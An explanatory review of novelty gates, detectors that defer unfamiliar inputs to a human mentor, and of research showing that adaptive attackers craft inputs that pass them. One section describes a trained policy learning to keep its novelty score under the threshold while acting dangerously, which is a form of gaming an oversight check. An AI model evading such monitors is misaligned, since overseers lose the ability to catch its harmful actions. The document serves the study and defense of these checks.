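# Do novelty detectors that can be attacked still add safety as one layer among several?

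## What a novelty gate does and what it means to attack one

A machine learning model learns from a set of examples and is then used on inputs that may look nothing like them. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A novelty detector, also known as an out-of-distribution detector, scores how unlike the training data an input is. Detectors are needed because models can give confident answers to inputs unlike any they were trained on. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it returned a digit every time, with an average confidence of 91%. A medical model with the same flaw would give a confident diagnosis for a scan unlike any in its training set, and no one would have a reason to check it.

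A novelty gate is a novelty detector with a threshold. Write $s(x)$ for the score of an input $x$, with higher values for less familiar inputs, and $t$ for the threshold. The rule is

$$
\text{act if } s(x)\le t, \qquad \text{defer if } s(x)>t .
$$

To defer is to hand the decision to a mentor, a term from Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's theory of a deferring agent. The mentor may be a human expert or a policy that people already have reason to trust. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which the model classifies inputs judged familiar and an expert examines only the rest. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on brain scans of healthy people and people with tumors. A scan from a patient with Alzheimer's disease belongs to neither group, so the classifier should pass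 it to a doctor.

The score measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. The gate sends many harmless inputs to the mentor because they are unusual, and it lets through dangerous inputs that resemble the training data. An attacker who knows the detector can often exploit the second kind of error by crafting a harmful input with a low score. Researchers disagree about how useful a gate still is once attackers can do this.

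### Four scores

Most of the evidence on attacks concerns four ways of computing $s(x)$.

The *maximum softmax probability* method uses one minus a classifier's largest class probability as the novelty score. The classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit $z_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the largest probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, even though it is a poor measure of confidence on its own. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data. A random CIFAR-10 picture scored as more familiar than a random picture from a collection of scenes about 95% of the time.

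*Energy.* Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into one number,

$$
s(x)=-T\log\sum_{k}\exp\!\big(z_k(x)/T\big),
$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so their overall size drops out, whereas energy keeps it. In one of their examples a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, almost the same, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The formula is still the standard one in *TriScore* (2026), which adds a correction for classes whose logits run high whatever the input.

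*Mahalanobis distance in feature space.* The inner layers of a network turn an input into a list of numbers, its features $f(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the training features in each class and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, which records how far and in which directions the features spread. The score is the distance to the nearest class, adjusted for that spread:

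$$
s(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).
$$

A novelty gate can score text by its likelihood under a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so improbable text scores high. Averaging keeps long texts from scoring high just because they are long.

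These scores respond to different kinds of novelty. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares softmax confidence with perplexity on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. With short film reviews as the familiar data and reviews of local businesses as the novel data, perplexity scored 98.7 and softmax confidence 57.5. When the novel data was news on topics absent from training, perplexity scored 60.2 and softmax confidence 78.9. The paper's explanation is that a classifier's confidence depends on the features that help it choose a label, while perplexity depends on the whole text, including style and subject.

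### Setting the threshold

Before deployment, an operator usually has plenty of ordinary inputs but few examples of what will turn out to be novel. Operators therefore tend to set the threshold $t$ using the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the gate flags. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial, describes the method. The operator scores $n$ clean inputs that were not used to fit the detector, chooses a tolerated rate $\alpha$, and sets $t$ to the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when the scores are sorted in increasing order. With 1,000 inputs and $\alpha=0.05$, $t$ is the 951st score, and a new input from the same source scores above it with probability at most 5%.

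The proof of the bound on false alarms requires only that the new ordinary input and the calibration inputs be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*). Readings that follow one another in time can break that assumption. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so a detector that assigned scores at random would meet the same bound while missing nearly all novel inputs.

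Misses therefore need to be measured separately. On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, Yamada and colleagues report that detectors set to accept 95% of familiar inputs let through between 32% and 91% of novel ones when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. (Their paper, like much of the field, counts a familiar input as a "positive", so it calls this figure a false positive rate. Here it is a miss rate, and a false alarm is always an ordinary input that the gate flags.) A better score reduces misses but does not eliminate them. At the same 5% false alarm rate, Liu and colleagues' energy score cut the miss rate from 51% to 33%, averaged over six sets of novel images, without retraining the network.

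Yamada and colleagues' remedy is to learn from the mentor, a human who labels every flagged input and a random fraction of the accepted ones. The system uses these labels to revise both the score and the threshold so that the miss rate stays under a chosen limit. This guarantee holds as long as the novel inputs come from one fixed distribution. When the kind of novelty changes, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system adapts, and an attacker can switch to a new kind whenever a trick stops working.

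Work on language models shows how much a detector's behavior depends on the data used to calibrate it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests a perplexity filter against the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. The filter's threshold is the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so it lets all of those requests through and is meant to catch only the garbled ones. At that setting it also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of attacks hidden in material that Google's Gemini model reads, instead sets its perplexity filter's threshold to give a chosen false alarm rate on harmless emails.

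### Opponents, from fog to a trained policy

The attacks considered here try to make a dangerous input look familiar, so that the system acts when it should defer, rather than make ordinary inputs look novel to overwhelm the mentor with false alarms. The attacker needs one input $x$ that leads the system to do something harmful and has $s(x)\le t$. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) separate attacks on the underlying classifier from attacks that also try to fool the detector, a distinction they say the literature has often blurred. They test 16 detectors using attacks on the classifier, so a good result is evidence almost solely about attackers who ignore the gate.

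The mildest challenge to a novelty gate is natural shift, a change in the inputs that nobody chose in order to fool the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes such as a camera that starts to blur, a sensor mounting that wears and vibrates, a software module that uses Celsius while the rest use Fahrenheit, and more fog than the designers planned for. A car built for Europe may encounter a Chinese traffic sign. It may also encounter a European sign so rare that the model never learned it, which is novel to the model even though the designers had promised to handle it. Natural shift can be severe, and the gate can miss it repeatedly, but it does not change in response to being caught.

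The next kind of attacker doesn't know about the gate and crafts an input only to fool the system. The gate may still catch that input if the crafting happens to push its features far from the training data, which raises a Mahalanobis score. But the crafting may also have no noticeable effect on the score. Catching these inputs is weak evidence that the gate would stop an attacker who knows about it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports a detector that flagged every crafted image but flagged none once the attack took the detector into account.

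An adaptive attacker knows what kind of defense is in place and designs the attack against it. With black-box access, the attacker learns about the gate only from its outputs. Each trial input may cost money or take time, and a flagged input may lead to a ban or an inquiry. With white-box access, the attacker knows the score function and the threshold, and can develop the attack on a private copy before sending anything to the real system. Lorenz and colleagues call the white-box attacker strictly stronger, since it can do everything a black-box attacker can. Secrecy could keep an attacker limited to black-box access, and query limits could then restrict how much the attacker learns.

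The last opponent is a policy trained against the gate. Suppose a learning system earns reward for finishing tasks and loses some each time the gate hands a task to the mentor. Training then favors any behavior that keeps the score under the threshold, including behavior that is just as dangerous, even if nobody intends this. Training may run millions of trials, and the policy isn't banned when one is flagged. If the gate computes its score from the policy's own features, every update also changes what the gate measures. A policy that learns only from the reward has less information than a white-box attacker, so it is not a stronger opponent in every respect. It ranks last because it gets so many trials and can influence the score in this way.

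### Ten thousand inputs

In this invented example, a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are naturally novel, and it would do harm if it acted alone on any of those 100. The gate catches 90 of them. Its false alarm rate is 5%, so it also flags 495 of the other 9,900, and the mentor reviews 585 inputs. About 85% of those reviews are false alarms. They matter less if reviews take little effort, but Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that a high rate of false alarms leads to alert fatigue and erodes trust in the system.

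Now an adaptive attacker adds 20 crafted inputs, and the gate catches none.

| Inputs | Per day | To the mentor | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Naturally novel | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Crafted by the attacker | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 10,020 | 585 | 9,435 |

The gate catches none of the 20 crafted inputs, but it still catches 90 of the other 100 dangerous inputs. Its overall miss rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%, but that figure is of little use because the attacker can change it at will. With 900 crafted inputs instead of 20, the gate would miss 91% of the dangerous inputs while still catching the same 90.

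Let $h$ be the harm from acting on one naturally novel input and $c$ the cost of one review, and assume that the mentor always decides correctly. The gate is worth using when $90h>585c$, that is, when the harm from one such input exceeds the cost of 6.5 reviews. This comparison leaves out the 20 crafted inputs because they do the same damage with or without the gate.

The 20 crafted inputs that the gate misses matter as soon as someone relies on it. Suppose that a guard model, a separate model trained to classify inputs or actions as harmful, ran alongside the gate and would have stopped 15 of the 20. If an operator removes the guard model because the gate seems to be doing well, those 15 get through and the system gains no protection in return. Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. A gate that misses every crafted input can still be worth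 including as one of those safeguards, provided that nobody treats a low score as sufficient reason to let the system act. The 20 inputs therefore show that a system shouldn't rely on the gate to decide when to defer, but they don't settle whether the gate is worth including.

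## The case that novelty gates protect only against natural shift

Skeptics argue that a gate which crafted inputs can pass is worth nothing against the people who craft them, so that natural shift is the only thing it protects against. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A novelty detector is itself a learned function, and it wrongly accepts some inputs.
2. An adaptive attacker can search for an input that is both harmful and accepted.
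3. The search is cheap.
4. Against such an attacker, therefore, the gate adds nothing.

Experiments can test the three premises. The conclusion is an inference from them and holds only if the search is as easy for a real attacker as it is for a researcher.

### Inputs that detectors wrongly accept

For detectors that read a classifier's confidence, there is a proof that blind spots exist. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes the logits in each region by a fixed linear formula. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never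 leaves, and from then on the logit of class $k$ is

$$
z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\, v_k\!\cdot x + a_k ,
$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region. The lead of the top class over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches one and the novelty score approaches zero. The result holds for almost every starting point, provided that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Along such a path, the network becomes more confident as the input gets farther from anything it has seen.

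The energy score can fail in the same way. Far along the path, it is roughly minus the largest logit, so if that logit keeps growing, the score keeps falling and the input is rated as more familiar. Mahalanobis distance usually does better on these inputs because the features grow with $\alpha$ and move away from every class mean.

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph's pixel values can't be scaled up indefinitely, and the theorem doesn't give a detector's error rate on the images it actually receives. Measurements such as Yamada and colleagues' do, and theirs showed high miss rates even without an attack. Blind spots also appear close to the training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a detector that estimates the density of training images around a new image's features. For 80% of the CIFAR-10 photographs they altered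 to fool a classifier, the detector rated the altered version as more typical than the original.

### Finding a harmful input that passes

The density estimator was one of ten detectors, taken from seven papers, that Carlini and Wagner defeated. All ten were designed to flag images that someone had altered slightly to make a classifier choose the wrong label, rather than images that were novel. An attacker faces the same kind of problem with these detectors as with a novelty gate, since the image must both cause the error and get past the detector.

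One of the ten detectors adds an extra class to the classifier for tampered images. It caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time and had to alter the digits only 10% more than on an unprotected network. A third attacker, who knew how the defender had trained the system but couldn't see the trained network, trained a copy on separate data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the original 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple data.

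Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues later tested attacks on novelty detectors themselves in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and eight other collections, including flowers, birds and handwritten digits, as the novel data. Their attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random novel image scores as more novel than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under attack, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector on an undefended network fell from 0.995 to 0.000. They also tried five ways of training networks to resist attack, each with four novelty scores, and all 20 combinations ended below 0.5 under attack, with the best at 0.415.

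These defenses therefore scored worse than chance in a test where the attacker alters both sets of images, making the novel ones look familiar and the familiar ones look novel. But someone trying to get a dangerous input past a gate controls only that input. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered the novel images alone, 12 of the 20 defended combinations stayed above 0.5, the score for guessing, on CIFAR-10, although none exceeded 0.65. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, only 3 did better than guessing. The undefended Mahalanobis detector fell to 0.495 on CIFAR-10, about chance. Attacks still severely damage a gate in this fairer test, but less than the worse-than-chance result suggests.

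The same experiments show why some earlier defenses had looked sound. Their designers had attacked the classifier and then checked whether the detector flagged the attacked inputs. One such defense had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the detector.

Lorenz and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, yet many of their 16 detectors failed to detect the attacked images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the energy score had an AUROC of about 0.001 against PGD, a standard attack that adjusts an image over many small steps. The score almost always rated attacked images as more familiar than untouched ones, presumably because the attack had made the classifier very confident in a wrong label. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.9995 against PGD but only 0.49, about chance, against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that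 flips the label. Neither attack took the detector into account, so even a gate's protection against unaware attackers depends on which attack they choose. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not ready for real-world use, but they do not regard surviving adaptive attacks as the ultimate goal for a novelty detector.

### Unrecognizable images that pass the gate

The usual attack alters an image slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. Borji instead altered images so heavily that people could no longer recognize them, while the classifier kept the original label with confidence near 1. These images are a good test for a novelty gate because they are plainly unlike the training data, so a working gate should send them to the mentor.

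The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a common image network, with every threshold set to a 5% false alarm rate on clean images not used to fit the detector. The softmax and energy scores flagged 0% of the crafted images at every size of alteration, because they use only the classifier's outputs, which were as confident as for an ordinary photograph. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of the crafted images, compared with 70% of real photographs of house numbers.

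When Borji then had the attack take the Mahalanobis score into account, detection fell from 100% to 0%. At least 99% of the images still kept their label, and the alterations were as large as before, so evading the detector had no measured downside for the attacker. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged 0% of the images, although the attack had never used it.

Borji concludes that the attacker only needs to know that a feature-distance detector is in use. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, in which both detectors computed their scores from the features of the same ResNet-18. The attacker had full access to that network, but not to the detector's fitted means and covariance.

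Changing the detector's design did not help much either. The table shows the share of images that each of four detectors flagged among ordinary images, images crafted without regard to the detectors, and two sets of adapted images.

| Detector | Ordinary | Crafted, not adapted | Adapted to the first detector | Adapted to both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer, shared covariance | 4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
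| Mahalanobis, last feature layer, one covariance per class | 4% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis, earlier layer | 5% | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbors, by angle between features | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attack on the first detector also defeated the second, which uses the same features in a different way. The detector on an earlier layer still caught 22% of the attacked images until the attack targeted both layers at once. The nearest-neighbor detector never caught any.

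The detector with one covariance per class at first seemed to resist the adaptive attack, flagging every adapted image. It did so because its threshold had been set on the same data used to fit it, which also made it wrongly flag 77% of fresh clean images. Once Borji set the threshold on held-out images, the apparent resistance disappeared.

The detector's success against unadapted attacks also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer, a different type of image network, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% of the crafted images before the attack was adapted and at most 1% afterward.

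These results are limited because the classifier's label stays correct in every case, meaning that it matches the photograph from which the attack started. The images show that a gate can accept something no person would recognize, but they don't show a system making a harmful decision as a result. Older experiments come closer to showing this. Azizmalayeri and colleagues got pictures of flowers past detectors for networks trained to recognize only animals and vehicles, and Carlini and Wagner got inputs accepted while making the classifier assign a wrong label of their choice.

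The evidence that people cannot recognize the images is also thin. In Borji's pilot, five people made 260 judgments in total and recognized 85% of the clean images. They recognized 9% of the unadapted images that were altered as much as those in the adaptive test, but that figure comes from only 23 judgments. The drop is too large to be explained by the small sample, though its exact size is uncertain. A second network, used as a stand-in for a human viewer, still recognized 48.5% of the images when they were altered even more.

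The most important limit on the skeptic's argument is that the images transfer poorly from one network to another. Borji crafted images on one network and checked how often a network of a different design gave them the same label. It did so about 97% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. With larger alterations, the ImageNet figure dropped to zero. An attacker without access to the actual network, or one very like it, would do badly on realistic images. Attacks built on copies of the network transferred well in Carlini and Wagner's experiment, but the attacker had trained those copies by the defender's own procedure on similar data. Borji's adaptive tests cover only CIFAR-10, so they don't show how well evading the detector transfers on harder images.

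### What defended detectors achieve

Researchers have kept building detectors meant to survive these attacks, and *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) has one of the stronger reported results. The method trains the network on attacked versions of the familiar images, so that an image and its attacked version end up with similar features. It places those features in two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, to capture different kinds of structure in the data. Training also favors solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect its performance, because training on attacked images otherwise tends to converge badly. The novelty score is the distance from an input's features to those of a nearby training image.

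The miss rates below are for CIFAR-10, with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images and attacks limited to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Detector | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, undefended | 17% | 75% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues' defense | 27% | 57% |
| Li and colleagues' defense | 22% | 29% |

This is a large improvement, and it held up reasonably well against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, which raised the miss rate to 32%. Doubling the permitted change to each pixel roughly doubled the miss rate. On CIFAR-100, the detector missed about half of the novel images with or without an attack, so an attacker could get past it by submitting unaltered novel images until one was accepted.

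The attacks in these tests came from a standard toolbox, and Li and colleagues describe none that targets their own distance score. Earlier defenses looked stronger than they were because they weren't tested against attacks designed for them, so the 29% is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could achieve. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked their own defense through the detector and measured an AUROC of 0.69, while Li and colleagues measured 0.80 for the same defense under their PGD attack. The two groups used different novel images and different numbers of attack steps, so the gap only suggests that targeting the detector makes an attack stronger.

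The new defense's performance also depends on which attack supplies its training images. Li and colleagues trained it on images from an attack called Jitter. When they substituted four other attacks, the average miss rate rose from 28% to between 59% and 86%. The version trained on PGD images missed 87% of novel images even without an attack. Defenses that work on the classifier's confidence also did worse than the Jitter-trained version. Li and colleagues report that this group, which includes the training method Hein and colleagues proposed as a remedy, had an average miss rate above 60% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100.

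All of these figures assume that the attacker makes only tiny changes to an image, which suits research on fooling classifiers without people noticing. But gates are often used because no person is checking the images, so the attacker doesn't need to be subtle. Borji's attack has a minimum size instead of a maximum. It took the Mahalanobis detector from 100% to 0%, even on a network that had been trained on attacked images and still classified 45% of images correctly under a conventional small-change attack. Detectors that average their score over random noise can come with proofs, but again for small changes. Florian Tramèr showed that detecting attacked inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, which helps explain why progress has been slow.

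The second premise therefore holds for an attacker with full access, at least for image detectors. Defended detectors are harder to attack when the attacker can make only small changes to the image, but none of the measurements shows one withstanding an attack designed for it with no limit on the size of the change.

### What the search costs

The search in these experiments took so little computing that anyone who can run the network can do it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues defeated the earlier defenses with ten steps per image. Each step runs the image once through the network and works backward to find a better change. Borji used 60 steps, though ten were enough when the attack did not target the detector.

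Designing an attack takes more skill than running it. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's study switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first attack, so they worked out why and redesigned the attack, which then succeeded 98% of the time. The detector forced them to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see them. A less experienced attacker might have stopped after the first attempt. However, the need for that skill tends to be temporary, because researchers publish their attacks and others can reuse them, as Carlini and Wagner did by releasing their code.

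The experiments don't measure how hard it is to attack a system in use. The researchers worked on their own machines and had direct access to the network. They could discard a failed attempt and try again, and no operator closed their account or questioned what they were doing. Even Carlini and Wagner's attacker with limited knowledge knew the training procedure and had data of similar size and quality. The third premise is true in the laboratory, but it applies to a deployed system only when the attacker has the same conditions there.

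### From a cheap search to a worthless gate

Let $H$ be the set of harmful inputs and $A$ the set that the gate accepts, and let $\kappa(x)$ be everything it costs an attacker to find and use the input $x$, including any penalty for failed attempts along the way. The cost that the gate adds is the difference between the cheapest harmful input it accepts and the cheapest harmful input overall:

$$
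\Delta=\min_{x\in H\cap A}\kappa(x)-\min_{x\in H}\kappa(x).
$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, since the gate only narrows the attacker's choice. It is also never larger than the first term, since the second term is not negative. If an attacker can find a harmful input that passes the gate with almost no effort, the first term is near zero, and so $\Delta$ is too. An easy search therefore implies that the gate adds almost no protection, as long as the third premise and the conclusion use the same $\kappa$.

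The experiments establish a low $\kappa$ for an attacker who loses only computing time when an attempt fails, can make unlimited attempts, and has the network itself or a faithful copy. If any of these conditions changes, the measured $\kappa$ no longer applies, even though the harmful input that passes the gate still exists.

Arguments that a beatable gate still adds safety deny that the attacker has unlimited attempts, faces no penalty for trying, or fully knows the defense. A cap on queries limits the number of attempts. Attempts carry a risk if a flagged query leads to a ban or an inquiry, and a second safeguard can increase that risk by flagging attempts the gate misses. The attacker knows less about the defense if it is secret or randomized, or if it uses several different detectors and the attacker knows only some of them. None of these measures helps against someone who has downloaded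 the whole system, including the gate, and can test attacks privately until one works, so the skeptic's conclusion holds for that attacker.

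## What can be proved about detecting attacks and about abstaining

Proofs can partly settle whether detectors keep failing because a good one is impossible or because nobody has built one yet, which experiments alone can't settle. One theorem shows that a detector able to catch slightly altered inputs is nearly as hard to build as a classifier that such inputs can't fool. Another shows that a learner that is allowed to abstain can limit its error rate even against an attacker who sees everything, as long as it can see the attacker's inputs before deciding when to abstain.

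### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) studies classifiers that may reject an input instead of labeling it. A classifier behind a novelty gate is one example, and it rejects an input by deferring. Such a classifier is robust at an ordinary input $x$, up to distance $\epsilon$, if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

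Tramèr proved that anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes half as large. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and submits the result, $\hat x$. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat x$ and, if the detector accepts, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches the points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for a point $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for $x'$.

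The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other point first, but that point can't be far from $x$:

$$
d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .
$$

The detector never accepts and mislabels an input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is the true label of $x$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

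Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. He worked out what classifier each detector's results implied and compared it with the best classifier then known. In 12 cases the implied classifier was far better. For example, the reported results for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied at least 81% accuracy, counting rejected attacks as successes, when attackers could change each pixel by 20 of 255 brightness levels. The theorem then implies that a classifier with no option to reject could reach 81% against changes of 10 levels, but the best known classifier reached only 59%. None of the 12 papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers hadn't tried adaptive attacks.

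### Limits of the reduction

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because it must search the neighborhood of $\hat x$ for an accepted point, and nobody can reliably solve that optimization problem for a neural network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist without a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that this gap helps designers much, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computation. Networks trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images can already classify every attacked training image correctly, but they fail on new ones. The reduction needs no more training data than the detector did. This argument about data rests on experience with current methods and isn't part of the proof.

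The theorem also doesn't rule out robust detectors. People presumably recognize slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers can exist, and Tramèr proved that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\epsilon$. This detector rejects an input whenever the classifier would give a different label to some point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. It therefore raises false alarms on ordinary inputs that lie close to a change of label. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right on about 79% of images under changes of 4 levels. A detector built from it would withstand changes of 8 levels on the same 79%, and would defer or err on the remaining fifth of ordinary images. Such a gate could be workable if a mentor had enough time to handle the deferred images and someone found a quick way to search for nearby points with a different label.

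Some defenses replace the exact search with a certificate, a computed proof that no small change to a given input can alter the result. Certified results avoid the testing problem and closely match the theorem. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified detector reached 37% accuracy against changes of 8 levels, and a certified classifier reached 39% against changes of 4 levels.

Alexander Meinke, Julian Bitterwolf and Matthias Hein have developed certificates for novelty detection itself. Each certificate puts an upper limit on a classifier's confidence within a small distance of a particular novel image. If that limit is below the gate's threshold for acting, the gate will send the input to the mentor however an attacker alters the image within that distance. The certificate doesn't cover novel images outside that distance, so an attacker who can choose any input can look for one that the gate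 accepts.

Tramèr's reduction has the same limit. It needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and he notes that the usual measure for a sticker or patch placed on an image doesn't obey it. The reduction also covers only inputs close to an ordinary one. Borji's unrecognizable images are far from any ordinary photograph, so the reduction doesn't predict how hard they are to detect.

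### A learner that may abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the restriction to small changes. The attacker may submit any input and knows the training data, the true labeling rule, the trained classifier and the algorithm that decides when to abstain. In return, the learner decides where to abstain only after collecting a batch of unlabeled test inputs.

Learning an interval on the number line shows why abstaining helps. Inputs inside some unknown interval are positive and all others are negative. If the training data contain positive examples, the left end of the interval must lie between the leftmost positive example and the nearest negative example to its left, and the right end lies in a similar gap. The learner abstains in those two gaps and classifies every other input correctly. Ordinary inputs seldom fall in the gaps, since none of the training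 inputs did.

The harder case is a training set with no positive examples, which resembles an operator's situation before the first attack. The interval lies in one of the gaps between neighboring training inputs, but the training data don't determine which one. Abstaining in every gap would mean abstaining everywhere, so the learner counts the test inputs in each gap, abstains in any gap that holds more than $k$, and labels all other test inputs negative. Since the true interval fits inside a single gap, the learner makes at most $k$ errors.

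With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and $k=100$, at most 1% of the answers are wrong. Fewer than 100 gaps can hold more than 100 test inputs each, so the attacker can force the learner to abstain in only about one gap in a hundred. If those gaps were of average size, about 1% of ordinary inputs would fall in them. An attacker who knows which gaps are widest can raise that share to between 5% and 6%.

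Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules. It first fits a classifier $h$ to the training data. Once the test batch arrives, it looks for a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs it has not yet abstained on. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no such classifier.

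When the search stops, the error rate is low because the true rule is itself a possible rival. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training data, so the search would have continued if $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch. False alarms are also rare. Each round rejects more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds, and no round rejects a training input. Because fresh ordinary inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, a rule built from so few simple classifiers is very unlikely to accept all the training inputs and still reject many fresh ones.

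How simple the classifiers must be depends on the VC dimension $d$ of their class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals $d=2$, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Let $n$ be the number of training inputs and also the size of the batch. The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the attacker submits, both the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the false alarm rate are at most

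$$
\epsilon^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.
$$

For intervals with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to 7.6%. Getting it below 1% takes about 830,000 training inputs and a batch of the same size. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes, no learner can get the sum of the two rates below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without an attacker, error rates fall roughly as $d/n$, so protection against arbitrary inputs requires much more data.

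### What the attacker can still do

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues limits the share of the batch that the learner rejects to at most $\epsilon^{*}$ plus the share that the attacker replaced. The limit has to grow with the attack, because a learner should abstain on the whole batch if an attacker replaces all of it with unintelligible inputs. In the interval example, an attacker who replaces 2,000 of 10,000 inputs can cause at most 2,763 abstentions. If abstaining means deferring to a mentor, a large attack mostly uses up the mentor's time, and the attacker must replace at least one input for each review beyond the first 763. Whether that is a good outcome depends on how many reviews the mentor can handle.

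The theorem limits the share of the whole batch that the learner gets wrong, so it may not stop a small attack. In the interval example, the 7.6% limit allows 763 errors, and the attacker described earlier, who submits 20 crafted inputs a day, could succeed with every one. The operator can set $\epsilon$ lower, but then false alarms rise. For intervals and batches of 10,000, a guarantee of at most $E$ errors comes with a bound on the false alarm rate of about $57/E$. With $E=20$, that bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The theorem is useful against spam, where an attacker profits from volume, but offers little to an operator for whom one success would be a disaster.

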